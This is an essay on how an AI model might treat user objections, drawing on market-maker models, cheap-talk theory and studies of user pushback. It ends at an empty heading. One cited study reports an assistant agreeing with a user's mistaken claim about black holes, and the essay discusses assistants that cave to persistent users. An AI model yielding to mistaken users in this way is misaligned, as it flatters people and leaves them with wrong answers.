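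*How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* points out that the price in Kyle's model moves towards whatever value the insider believes in, whether or not that belief is correct. Kyle assumes that it is, so an assistant that copied this rule would need separate evidence that its confident users tend to be right.

Real prices don't follow the straight line either. *The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025) studied Tokyo Stock Exchange records from 2012 to 2018 that identify who placed each order. Price impact grew roughly with the square root of an order's total size, so an order four times as large moved the price about twice as far. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024) found the same pattern in eight years of data covering every account that traded the exchange's liquid stocks.

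Maitrier and colleagues also shuffled the traders' identities to create artificial large orders from unrelated trades, and these had the same impact as real ones. They conclude that price impact is essentially mechanical and has little to do with what traders know. This isn't settled, because a Bayesian model by Saddier and Marsili, which builds on Glosten and Milgrom's, also produces a square-root law when dealers don't know how many traders are informed. Still, the Tokyo data don't support a general rule that whoever pushes harder knows more.

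### One user, many objections

If 20% of users are informed and half of the others object at random, a bare objection is 1.5 times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right. If the assistant treats every repeat as new, equally strong evidence, its confidence in the 1874 date falls from 80% to 73% after one objection, 64% after two, 54% after three and 44% after four, when it considers its answer more likely wrong than right.

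This would be correct if four unconnected users had each objected once. But if one user has typed the same sentence four times, the right figure may be 73% throughout. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) use the term "persuasion bias" for failing to allow for repetition in the information one receives. In their model, people's influence on a group depends on their connections as well as their accuracy. An assistant with this bias would be influenced most by its most persistent users.

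In *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman explains when a second opinion adds no evidence to a first. He considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they would agree whether the guru was right or wrong. A follower who agrees only 40% of the time also adds none, as long as the rate is the same when the guru is right as when the guru is wrong.

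The same reasoning applies when a user objects a second time. The likelihood ratio for the second objection depends only on users who have already objected once. If 80% of them would repeat themselves whether the answer was right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and the repeat should not change the assistant's confidence in its answer. *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general. For instance, a follower may be good at choosing whom to follow. That possibility matters less when users are only repeating themselves.

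Persistence is much more informative in the version of Kyle's model with many auctions. There, noise traders' orders in one auction are unrelated to their orders in the next, while the insider keeps trading in the same direction. A long run of selling therefore points to an insider, and if trading is continuous, the price reflects all of the private information by the end. Unlike noise traders, mistaken users can be just as persistent as informed ones, because a user who has confused the station with the next one down the line will still be confused a minute later.

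Actual order flow is closer to the user's case. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* shows that the direction of an order for Vodafone shares in London helped to predict the direction of orders 10,000 trades, or about ten days, later. Traders might be copying each other or splitting large orders into small pieces, and *Behind the price* (2017) reports that the evidence favours splitting. If each piece moved the price as much as a surprising order would, anyone could predict the next price change, so an order's effect on the price has to depend on the orders before it. In the Tokyo data, an order's impact depended on its total size and hardly at all on the number of pieces. By the same logic, an objection spread over five messages should count about as much as the same objection made in one.

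Some repeated objections are only partly independent. Three users might all have read the same local history website, each with a chance of misreading it. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each report is right 65% of the time. The last column applies the paper's figures to an assistant that starts out 80% confident in its answer and receives three such objections.

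| Correlation between the reports' being correct | Worth in independent reports | Confidence after three objections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 58% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 65% |
| 1 | 1 | 68% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes about two thirds of what the second and third objections would otherwise add. But ignoring every repeat is also a mistake if the reports are partly independent. Shao and colleagues told language models to count each source only once. In the 744 cases where the reports were independent given the truth, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost exactly, and their probabilities were on average further from the correct ones than without it.

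By default, models don't all treat repetition the same way. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models preferred repeated information even when it came from the same source, while Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that successive pieces of evidence had a smaller effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

### When persistence is evidence

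A statement can be informative even when it is repeated word for word. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, consider two people who start with the same beliefs, receive different information and take turns stating a probability. If both update rationally, they must eventually agree, but they can first repeat the same two conflicting probabilities for any number of rounds.

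In an example from *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), two speakers state a probability of 1/4 four times between them, then one says 3/4 and the other agrees. Some of the repeats ruled out possibilities in which the speaker would have been certain and said 0 or 1. The listener can infer this only because the speaker would have changed the figure if the evidence had warranted it. A user's repeated objection therefore gives no information if the user would have repeated it regardless of the evidence.

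*Rational Dialogues* also shows that if one speaker claims to be 100% certain, the other must agree at once, because the claim is equivalent to having a proof. But this depends on both speakers being rational and knowing that the other is. An assistant doesn't know that a user who types "I'm 100% sure" is rational, so it doesn't have to agree.

A user's persistence becomes more informative once the assistant has explained its answer. Suppose the assistant answers the first objection by saying that 1874 comes from the railway company's annual report, and that people often confuse this station with the next one, which opened in 1871. A user who had made that mistake might drop the objection, but a user who has the opening-day poster on the wall probably would not. Goldman likewise allows that a second opinion can count if the person considered the reasons and possible rebuttals before agreeing.

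For example, suppose the assistant is right in 800 of 1,000 conversations and, as before, 20% of users are informed and half of the others object at random. In the first round, users object to 320 right answers and 120 wrong ones, with 40 of the objections to wrong answers coming from informed users. After an objection, the assistant's confidence in its answer is therefore 73%. Suppose that after reading its reasons, 90% of the informed objectors persist but only 30% of the others do. Users then still object to 96 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so if a user persists, the assistant's confidence should fall to 62%. If the user drops the objection instead, it should rise to 79%.

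The second objection is some evidence here because the explanation affected the two groups differently. If the assistant had only repeated "1874", mistaken users would have had no reason to stop objecting, so it would have learned little from a second objection. A repeated objection can also be informative if the user has checked in the meantime, for example by walking to the platform to read the plaque. The second message then partly reports a new observation, even if the wording is the same.

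One person's persistence can show only so much, because some mistaken people never back down. Suppose all 40 of the informed objectors in this example and a tenth of the uninformed ones never stop objecting. After a very long argument, 32 of the remaining objectors are disputing a right answer and 48 are disputing a wrong one. The assistant's confidence should then be 40%, and further repetition should not lower it. If it had treated each of twenty identical objections as new evidence with a ratio of 1.5, its confidence would have fallen to about 0.1%.

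## Three differences between an order and an objection

The comparison between a sell order and an objection rests on an argument with six premises:

1. An assistant gives a probability to a claim, as a dealer gives a value to an asset.
2. Someone then objects or sells, and neither the assistant nor the dealer can see that person's motive.
3. Some people object or sell because of what they know, and others would do the same whatever the truth.
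4. People who object or sell because of a false belief pay for their mistake.
5. People who know more gain at the expense of the assistant or the dealer.
6. An objection or an order conveys only a direction and a strength.

The first three premises hold about as well for conversations as for markets, and Bayes' rule requires only those three, so an assistant should revise its probability the way a dealer does. The last three describe markets well but conversations badly, so an assistant should not copy any dealer behaviour that depends on them without a separate justification.

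### What a wrong objection costs

The dealer in the earlier example bids $72.73 for an asset that pays $100 if the station opened in 1874. Someone who sells when the date is right gives up $100 for $72.73 and loses $27.27. A trader who just wants to make money will therefore sell only if they think the date has less than a 73% chance of being right. A user with any doubt at all, however, can type "that's wrong" in a few seconds.

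Some messages are credible because the sender has to give something up to send them. *Giving and Receiving Advice* (Sobel, 2013) mentions workers who pay for education that makes them no more productive, to convince an employer. An objection is closer to what economists call cheap talk, a message that the sender gives up nothing to send and the receiver can't check.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much such a message can convey. A sender knows some quantity and sends a message about it to a receiver, whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the quantity lies in.

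For example, suppose a user knows what their car is worth, and the assistant knows only that the value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10,000. The assistant aims for an accurate estimate, but the user is about to sell the car and wants an estimate $1,000 too high. If the assistant believed exact figures, every user would add $1,000, and the assistant could no longer trust the figures. The user can credibly convey only whether the car is worth more or less than $3,000, and the assistant then estimates the middle of that range, $6,500 or $1,500. The owner of a $3,000 car would like an estimate of $4,000, which is equally far from both estimates. Owners of cheaper cars therefore prefer the low estimate and owners of more expensive cars prefer the high one, so nobody gains by lying.

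The limit depends on how much the two sides' interests differ. If the user wanted only $500 extra, the message could distinguish three ranges, with boundaries at about $1,300 and $4,700. If the user wanted more than $2,500 extra, no message would convey any information.

A user who asks when a station opened usually just wants the right date, which is also what the assistant is trying to give. A user who knows the date has a reason to state it and no reason to lie, so an objection can be fully informative even without a penalty for being wrong. The lack of a penalty therefore weakens the analogy between an order and an objection less than it first seems to. A trader's money at risk and a user's wish for the right answer both make people more likely to speak up when they have grounds to.

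A user's objection still has to have some effect on the assistant's answer. Cheap-talk models always have an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to make any of them informative. An assistant that never changed its answer could push its users into that equilibrium.

Users who ask whether a shop owes them a refund may want a particular answer. Suppose 20% of users are informed and a tenth of the others object whatever the answer. If the informed users all want the truth, an objection has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and lowers an assistant's confidence from 80% to 53%. If a quarter of the informed users would object to any answer that went against them, even a correct one, the ratio falls to 2.15 and the assistant's confidence should fall only to 65%. People seem to allow for this kind of bias, though perhaps not fully. In an experiment by Chung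 and Harbaugh, an expert recommended one of two actions to a decision maker who could also choose neither. When decision makers knew that the expert favoured one of the actions, they partly discounted a recommendation for it.

### Whether confident people are right

A user with no motive to fake certainty can still be certain and wrong. Traders who are often wrong lose money and may eventually stop trading, but a user who wrongly corrects an assistant may never find out.

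Experiments on pairs of people give some idea of how far to trust confidence. In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues showed each pair two brief displays of striped patches, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. When the two had similar visual sensitivity and could talk freely, the pair did better than its better member alone, even without being told whether their answers were right. When one person was much more sensitive than the other, the pair did worse than its better member.

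A simple model accounts for both results. Each person's confidence is the contrast difference they perceive divided by the typical size of their own errors, and the pair adds the two together. If s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities, then:

pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ √2

Two people who each have a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together. If one person's sensitivity is only 0.3, the pair reaches 0.92, which is worse than the better person alone. The pair breaks even when the weaker person has about 41% of the better person's sensitivity. Pairing can hurt because the weaker person sounds sure almost as often as the better one, and the pair gives their confidence equal weight. If the pair also accounted for each person's reliability, its sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), or 1.04 in the second case, so even the weaker person would help a little.

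An assistant that gave every user's "I'm certain" the same weight would make the same mistake as these pairs. It would also have less chance to correct the mistake, because most users are strangers to it, whereas people who work through many trials together can learn how good their partner is.

In *Does Interaction Matter?*, Bang and colleagues (2014) tested a cruder rule, the confidence heuristic, which is to accept whichever answer comes with more confidence. Its success depended on how similar the two people were in reliability. For dissimilar partners, it did far worse than letting them talk.

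A more confident answer can even be more likely to be wrong. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired the recorded answers of people who had worked alone and took the more confident answer from each pair. This improved accuracy on questions that most people got right, but on questions that most people got wrong, the more confident person was more often the mistaken one.

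Where a popular myth is more familiar than the truth, a claim of certainty could therefore make an objection weaker evidence. If the claim halved a likelihood ratio of 3.5, the assistant's confidence should fall from 80% to 70%, rather than to the 53% it would reach by ignoring the user's tone.

None of these experiments involved people correcting a machine, and quick judgements of contrast are very different from questions about railway history. The experiments support the fairly modest conclusion that confidence helps when the people involved are about equally reliable and the question doesn't mislead most of them. An assistant should have evidence on both points before it lets a user's tone change its answer much.

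### Learning from people who know more

An informed trader gains at the dealer's expense, but when an informed user corrects the station's date, nobody loses and the user gets a better answer.

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's 1982 no-trade theorem concerns rational traders who have no outside reason to trade, such as raising cash, and who all know how the others get their information. Among such traders, an offer to sell suggests that the seller knows something bad. Potential buyers therefore refuse, and nobody can profit from private information.

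Unlike a market, which needs noise traders, a conversation can work without uninformed users. If every user were informed, every objection would be right and the assistant could accept them all, and users would still have a reason to object.

A dealer responds to informed traders in two ways. It infers from a sale that the asset is probably worth less, and it protects itself by bidding below its current valuation. In the Glosten–Milgrom model, the bid and the dealer's valuation after a sale are both $72.73, which makes the two responses easy to confuse. The dealer needs the low bid only because it must name a price before it sees the order. An assistant can say 80% first and 73% after an objection without losing anything, so it can make the same kind of inference as the dealer without lowering its first estimate in advance.

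The two can be separated even in markets. *Information Chasing versus Adverse Selection* (Pinter, Wang and Zou, 2022) models dealers who offer informed clients good prices to learn from them. A client pays to acquire information, then asks several dealers for a bid and an ask on a chosen quantity, without revealing whether it wants to buy or sell. It trades with the dealer offering the best price, and nobody else sees the trade. Afterwards, uninformed customers ask the same dealers for prices.

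The dealer who traded with the informed client now has an advantage. If the client sold, that dealer lowers its prices, attracts customers who want to buy and leaves the sellers to its rivals. The rivals know they tend to win the customers an informed dealer would avoid, so they quote cautiously, and the informed dealer profits.

Suppose the asset will turn out to be worth $1 more or $1 less than its current price, with equal probability. Let η measure the precision of the client's information, q the quantity the client trades and m the number of uninformed customers, who trade one unit each. The distance from the middle price to the bid or ask that the informed client receives is:

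half-spread = η − mη ÷ (2q)

The first term is the dealer's expected loss per unit to the informed client. The second is what the dealer expects to earn later from the information, divided by the number of units in the client's order. If the client is right 80% of the time, η is 0.6. With 1,000 uninformed customers and an order for 500 units, the dealer loses $300 to the client and earns $300 from the others. The half-spread for the informed client is zero, while the uninformed customers pay $0.30 a unit on average.

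The dealer still learns from the trade, even though it quoted no spread to protect itself. After a sale, it makes the full Bayesian inference and lowers its estimate of the asset's value by $0.60.

A dealer has this incentive only if it knows whom it is trading with, can keep the trade private and has other customers to profit from. Exchanges that hide traders' identities or immediately publish trades remove the incentive. A client's better price also depends on its general reputation for being well informed. In the model, the same client gets a worse price when it has unusually good information about a particular trade, since otherwise it could get a better deal by misrepresenting what it knew.

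Both predictions fit the market for UK government bonds between August 2011 and December 2017. Pinter and colleagues used regulatory records that identify both sides of each trade, covering 21 main dealers and 576 clients. They classed 97 hedge funds and asset managers as informed, based on their trading profits. These clients paid about half a basis point less than unsophisticated clients who traded with the same dealer on the same day, or about £50 on a £1 million trade. But an informed client paid more in months when its own trades predicted prices better. Dealers also did better against uninformed clients in months when they gave informed clients better prices. Information chasing would produce this pattern, although the data don't rule out every other reason a dealer might favour a client.

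Dealers in foreign exchange don't always chase information. Kathitziotis (2025), in *Essays in Market Microstructure*, includes a study with Geir Bjønnes and Carol Osler of one large bank's euro–dollar trades during 68 days in 2012, with 2,388 clients and about 257,000 client trades. They judged how well informed a client was by how far the price moved in its favour in the minute after it traded. The effect on the bank's markup depended on the type of client:

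| Type of client | Change in markup when a client is one standard deviation better informed |
|---|---|
| Brokers | 0.51 pips lower |
| Client banks | 0.31 pips higher |
| Hedge funds | 0.49 pips higher |
| Commodity trading firms | 0.96 pips higher |
| Companies, private clients and low-leverage funds | No clear change |

The average markup was 0.44 pips (a pip is $0.0001 per euro). On 253 trades, the bank gave clients a better price than the professional market did. Over the next two minutes, the price moved 0.47 pips in those clients' favour on average, which left the bank time to use what it had learned.

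Kathitziotis suggests that speed partly explains the difference between clients. A dealer has little time to use information from a high-frequency trader before the whole market has it. Among hedge funds, the bank's markup rose about three times as steeply with information if the fund traded at high frequency.

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. *Bid-Ask Spreads in OTC Markets* (Bjønnes, Kathitziotis and Osler, 2016), an earlier analysis of the bank's trades, put them at only about 0.1 pips for brokers, hedge funds and client banks. Its results also suggest that much of what a dealer charges has nothing to do with what it believes. Small and medium-sized firms paid 22.7 pips on average, while hedge funds paid 0.03. Information explained less than 1% of that gap, and more than half came from the smaller firms' reliance on telephone calls and other direct dealing.

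Even the overall link between informed trading and wide spreads is unreliable. In *Chasing private information*, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta examined more than 5,000 stock and option trades based on non-public information. Spreads were on average 10% lower for stocks and 20% lower for options when informed investors were present. This may be partly because these investors often post their own prices and wait, which adds to the supply of offers.

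An assistant is in an even better position than a dealer chasing information. It can use a correction in the same conversation, without facing rivals or having to recover a loss from anyone else. A developer could also use one user's correction, but only after checking it, to improve answers for others, as the dealer uses what it learns from one customer when trading with later ones.

### Why hedged wording is not a spread

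Hedged wording such as "probably 1874" shows how unsure the assistant is now, whereas the spread in the Glosten–Milgrom model shows how far the next order would move the dealer's belief. A hedge is therefore not the assistant's version of a wide spread, though both look like caution.

Suppose an assistant gives a 50% chance of rain in a town on this date next year. It should hedge heavily, but no user knows any better, so neither agreement nor an objection would change its estimate, and the equivalent of a market maker's spread is zero.

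Now suppose the assistant is 95% sure which version of a program a user has installed. It can state the version with very little hedging, but nine in ten users would know if it was wrong. If half of the remaining users object whether or not the answer is right, an objection should lower the assistant's confidence to 50%, and agreement should raise it to 99.7%. The gap between those two figures, which corresponds to a market maker's bid-ask spread, is almost 50 points.

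An invitation to correct the answer is closer to a spread. If the assistant says "You have version 3.2, unless you've updated it this week," the user knows what information would change the answer. Saying "You may possibly have version 3.2" would express more doubt than the assistant should have, without telling the user what to check.

Vague answers can also discourage useful corrections. If the station opened in 1876, a user with the opening-day poster would object to "1874" but not to "some time in the 1870s". The vaguer answer protects the assistant from error, as a wide spread protects a dealer from loss, but it also keeps the assistant from learning the exact date. An assistant that is 80% sure should normally name the year and say how sure it is.

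### What reasons add

A sell order comes without an explanation, but a user who objects can name another answer, describe how they know it, or quote a document. Each of these changes the likelihood ratio.

Just naming another answer can make a large difference. Suppose the assistant gives 1874 an 80% chance and 1871 an 8% chance, and spreads the remaining 12% over other years. As before, 20% of users are informed, and a tenth of the others object at random. Informed objectors name the true year, and 5% of uninformed objectors name 1871.

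In 10,000 such conversations, users would say "it was 1871" about 200 times. The year would be 1871 in 163 of these and 1874 in 32. The assistant should therefore switch to 1871 with 82% confidence. If the user had only denied the answer without naming another year, 1874 would still be the most likely year, at 53%.

But the next station down the line opened in 1871, and users may confuse the two. If that confusion leads half of the groundless objectors to name 1871, users will name that year about 560 times, and 1874 will be right in 320 of those cases. The assistant should then keep 1874, with 57% confidence. A specific alternative is strong evidence when mistaken users would be unlikely to name it, and much weaker evidence when a shared confusion leads them to it.

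The absence of evidence that the assistant can check may also be informative. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that a line of research Grossman and Milgrom each began in 1981 assumes people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Economists call this verifiable disclosure. Models of cheap talk make the opposite assumption, that people can say anything.

Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman who displays a chart of one model's projected lifetime costs. A buyer might wonder about the models without a chart. Suppose five furnaces are worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000 to a buyer, and each seller can prove the value of theirs for free. If no seller showed proof, the buyer would pay the average, $3,000, for any of them. The sellers of the two best furnaces would then show proof. The remaining three would be worth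 $2,000 on average, so the seller of the $3,000 furnace would show proof too. That would leave an average of $1,500, and the seller of the $2,000 furnace would follow. A buyer can therefore conclude that a seller who shows nothing has the worst furnace.

This reasoning suggests that an objection without evidence should count for less if informed users could easily show theirs. How much less depends on how many of them would show it. The table keeps the same mix of users and assumes that 5% of groundless objectors also offer something as evidence, such as a poster from the wrong station.

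| Informed objectors who give evidence | Confidence in the original answer after a bare objection | Confidence after an objection with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 40% |
| 50% | 63% | 13% |
| 100% | 80% | 7% |

In the bottom row, the assistant learns nothing from a bare objection, because any user who knew better would have given evidence. In the top row, a bare objection lowers the assistant's confidence almost as much as it would if the assistant ignored the lack of evidence.

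Which row applies depends on the question. A programmer who says a command fails can usually paste the error message, but a woman who says her grandmother worked at the station before 1874 may have only a family story. A nurse may know that a ward does something differently but have no right to share the records. A user whose screen lacks the button the assistant described can hardly document that it is missing. Treating a failure to give evidence as a sign of ignorance would penalise everyone here except the programmer.

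The furnace argument also assumes that buyers know the sellers have proof. An assistant doesn't know whether a user has any, and people often send a short first message before they explain themselves. The assistant can therefore infer little from a first objection that comes without evidence. It can infer more if it has asked how the user knows and the user, who could easily have answered, only repeats the denial.

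Most objections combine bare assertion with material that is harder to fake. Kartik's (2004) *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* models a sender with two channels, one where lying carries no penalty and one where it does. As the penalty shrinks, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk. So if a user gains from inventing a quotation that nobody can look up, the quotation is little better evidence than the words "I'm certain", however scholarly it looks. A page number in a book that the assistant can open is better evidence, whether or not the user sounds sure.

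Reasons help only if the assistant can judge how strong they are. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models act as the court in criminal trials from London's Old Bailey and gave them evidence over three rounds. The models received no special instructions on how to update. Larger ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, responded to the strength of the evidence and were partly unaffected by its order. Where pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the larger models' probabilities correlated moderately with those from Bayes' rule, and the smaller models' correlated less. The models eventually saw all the evidence, so the experiment didn't test whether a model draws sensible conclusions from evidence that someone has left out.

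## How much real users' pushback says about the answer

A dealer who doesn't know what share of its customers are informed can estimate it from trading records. The usual method counts each day's purchases and sales, without identifying individual informed traders. It assumes that people with the same private information all trade in one direction, while noise traders' orders roughly cancel out.

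David Easley developed the method with Kiefer, O'Hara and Paperman (1996). In their model, private information about a stock exists on some days, again with probability α. Let k be the number of extra orders that informed traders place on those days, and b and s the usual daily numbers of purchases and sales by everyone else. The share of orders that come from informed traders, called the probability of informed trading or PIN, is:

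PIN = αk ÷ (αk + b + s)

Suppose that over 100 days, a stock has about 40 purchases and 40 sales on 70 days, 80 purchases and 40 sales on 15 days, and 40 purchases and 80 sales on the other 15. Under the model, informed traders placed the 40 extra orders on each of the 30 lopsided days. That makes 1,200 of the 9,200 orders, so PIN is 13%. Real data don't fall into such neat groups, so researchers choose the values of α, k, b and s that make the actual daily counts most probable.

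The only data are the counts of trades started by buyers and by sellers, and even these involve some guesswork about who started each trade. The model assumes that private information caused the imbalances between the two counts. Kiefer and colleagues applied the model to stocks on the New York Stock Exchange and found that informed trading was less likely in heavily traded stocks.

### Whether PIN measures information

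Easley, Hvidkjaer and O'Hara (2002) found that stocks with a high PIN earned higher returns, as if investors wanted compensation for trading against people who knew more. In *Why is PIN priced?*, Duarte and Young (2009) split PIN into a part related to information and a part related to illiquidity, meaning how hard a stock is to trade, and found that only the illiquidity part was linked to returns. They also argued that PIN is biased because purchases and sales of real stocks tend to rise together, which the model behind PIN can't reproduce.

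In *Does the PIN model mis-identify private information*, Duarte, Hu and Young (2017) examined how the model classified individual days for about 1,060 New York stocks a year from 1993 to 2012. In the model, only private information can raise the expected number of trades, so busy days look informed. From 2002 on, the model's classifications for the typical stock matched those of a much cruder rule on about 85% of days. That rule counts a day as informed whenever trading is above the year's average. But people also trade more for tax reasons, or because they disagree about public news.

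Nobody can observe private information directly, so even this criticism rests on an assumption about what drives trading. Some researchers have instead studied trades they know were informed. Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012), in *Do prices reveal the presence of informed trading?*, looked at investors who were quietly building large stakes in companies. Two measures of adverse selection, PIN and Kyle's λ, were lower when these investors were trading. Ahern, in *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, used illegal insider trades. The imbalance between purchases and sales helped to detect insiders whose information would soon be out of date, but not insiders with more time, who picked moments when trading was easy.

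A developer who only counts objections has the same problem. In the thousand station conversations, users objected to 8% of the answers. That rate fits the assumed population, in which 15% of users are informed, but it fits equally well if no one is informed and 8% object at random. Looking for answers that attract unusually many objections would not show whether users are informed, because a right answer that contradicts a popular myth attracts them too.

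To tell the two populations apart, the developer has to find out whether the answers were right. Bogousslavsky, Fos and Muravyev (2024) did something similar in finance in *Informed Trading Intensity*, training a machine-learning model on known informed trades. Checking a chatbot's answers should often be easier, since anyone with the right archive can look up when a station opened. The developer also needs only the rates at which users object to wrong answers and to right ones, not the identities of the informed users.

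### Objections in real conversations

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, reports both rates for conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged a position that the user had stated as their own. The conversations date from April 2023 to July 2025 and come from WildChat, a public collection of chats by people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether each challenge was correct and whether the user's next message was pushback.

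Among users who replied, 19.3% pushed back when the challenge was correct and 23.8% when it was incorrect. Huang doesn't calculate a likelihood ratio, but these rates imply one of about 1.2 (23.8 ÷ 19.3). Such pushback would lower an assistant's confidence in its answer from 80% to 76%. The simple model, in which informed users never err, gives the same rates if 4.5% of users are informed and a fifth of the others object whether the answer is right or wrong.

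A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, relabelled a smaller sample. By its labels, users pushed back against 13.8% of 80 correct challenges and 26.6% of 64 incorrect ones. Pushback is then about 1.9 times as likely when the challenge is incorrect, and the assistant's confidence falls to 67%.

Both estimates are imprecise. A rough calculation from the published intervals and counts suggests that the first judge's labels are compatible with ratios from 0.9 to 1.7, and the second judge's with ratios from just under 1 to 3.8. An assistant that starts out 80% confident in its answer could therefore end up anywhere from 51% to 81% confident. Huang also had not planned to compare correct and incorrect challenges, so the result is exploratory.

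The labels are also uncertain, because the two judges agreed only moderately about which challenges were correct. "Incorrect" often meant that an objection or refusal was unwarranted, rather than that the assistant had its facts wrong. Random labelling mistakes move the measured ratio towards 1. Suppose users push back against 10% of correct challenges and 40% of incorrect ones, a true ratio of 4. If a quarter of the labels in each group are wrong, the measured rates would be 17.5% and 32.5%, a ratio of about 1.9.

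Missed pushback matters less, even though the judge caught only about 45% of users' disagreements on a separate set of conversations. If it misses the same fraction of correct and incorrect challenges, both rates shrink by the same factor and their ratio stays the same.

The conversations are also unusual. Huang used only the clearest challenges, and in a random sample of 50 challenges only 8–10% of users pushed back. More importantly, every user in the data had already taken a position. They pushed back after 20.5% of challenges, compared with 8.2% of replies that endorsed their view. Many may just have been defending what they had said. Someone who asks when a station opened usually has no date to defend, so groundless pushback from such users is probably rarer and an objection more informative.

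The endorsements give some support for this. When the assistant agreed with a correct position, 7.2% of users still pushed back, compared with 12.2% when it agreed with an incorrect one. With that ratio of 1.7, pushback would lower an 80% chance that the answer is correct to 70%. However, it is odd to dispute an assistant that has just agreed with you, so we may learn little about ordinary corrections from these cases.

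All these rates leave out users who never replied. A user who knows the assistant is wrong may close the window instead of objecting, and real users left slightly more often after a challenge than after an endorsement. If informed users are the ones who leave, the remaining objections will look less informative than users' knowledge would suggest.

Developers can have a language model play the user, but an assistant tuned on simulated users like the one in Huang's main test would give way too easily to real people. That simulated user, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back against 21.1% of correct challenges and 48.8% of incorrect ones. The ratio is 2.3, nearly twice the ratio for real users by the same judge's labels, so Luna's pushback was stronger evidence that a challenge was incorrect. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken argument that nothing ever falls into a black hole.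 The real user repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained what was wrong with it.

### When a correction helps

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion about user feedback than the ratio of 1.2, which makes it look almost worthless. They collected negative feedback from real conversations and had two models revise the criticised answers, once with the feedback and once without. A judge model then decided whether each revision resolved the user's complaint. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, resolved 89% of complaints with the feedback and 70% without it. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, resolved 53% with it and 26% without.

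This test used only some of the users' feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted corrections that would improve a model for everyone, so they had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to all future users with the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan, that feedback would be excluded because others who ask for a pasta recipe may eat meat. The filter kept 47.9% of the feedback. A human annotator reviewed 165 of its decisions and marked 86% as correct.

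"Resolved" here means only that the judge decided the revision did what the feedback asked. Nobody established whether the user was right, so a model that gave way to a mistaken user could be counted as successful. On these real conversations, the judge's decisions agreed only weakly with a human's.

A second experiment avoids this problem by starting from known errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model add errors to good answers, for example by removing a condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. They generated feedback at three levels of detail. The table shows how many more errors each model fixed with feedback than without it.

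| What the feedback contained | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| How to fix the error | 9 points more | 32 points more |
| What the problem was | 6 points more | 17 points more |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 3 points more | 10 points more |

Specific corrections helped about three times as much as bare denials. In one category, denials even made things worse. When answers had been damaged by reversing a cause and its effect, Gemini fixed 85% of the errors without feedback but only 80% after a message like "Nope."

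Every answer in this experiment was wrong, so it can't show how often users object to right answers or give a likelihood ratio. Its results are compatible with Huang's. If an assistant is right 80% of the time and pushback has a ratio of 1.2, about 24% of the answers that draw pushback are wrong. A good correction can greatly improve those answers, but an assistant that accepts every objection puts the other 76% at risk.

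Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found a weakness in machine judges that affects how to read Huang. They took real complaints that a model had resolved only with the feedback's help, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether the revision made with the feedback or the one made without it was better. It chose the one made with feedback in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Judges did worst on errors that a similar model could not fix alone. They tended to reward style and apparently lacked the same knowledge the reviser had lacked.

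When a user has information that language models lack, a judge with this weakness is likely to rate the assistant's wrong answer as correct and count the user's objection as groundless. The true ratio could therefore be higher than the ratio measured with either of Huang's judges, and adding a third machine judge with similar training would not reveal the error.

The same weakness may explain some of the pessimism in Liu, Zhang and Choi's *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn negative feedback, either using the feedback or working only from the original request. A model trained to score answers rated the version that used the feedback higher only 48% of the time, even when it was given the feedback, and 19% of the time when it wasn't.

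Liu and colleagues then trained two small models on the rewritten answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, training on answers that used the feedback worked better than training on the fresh answers in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it worked worse in all four. GPT-4 graded both tests, so bias in its grading might again explain part of the results. Liu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may get worse at following clear instructions.

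The category of negative feedback was also much broader than pushback. It included requests such as labeling an axis on a plot, which hardly show that the plot was wrong. Praise was also unreliable, because some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

### Public facts and the user's own situation

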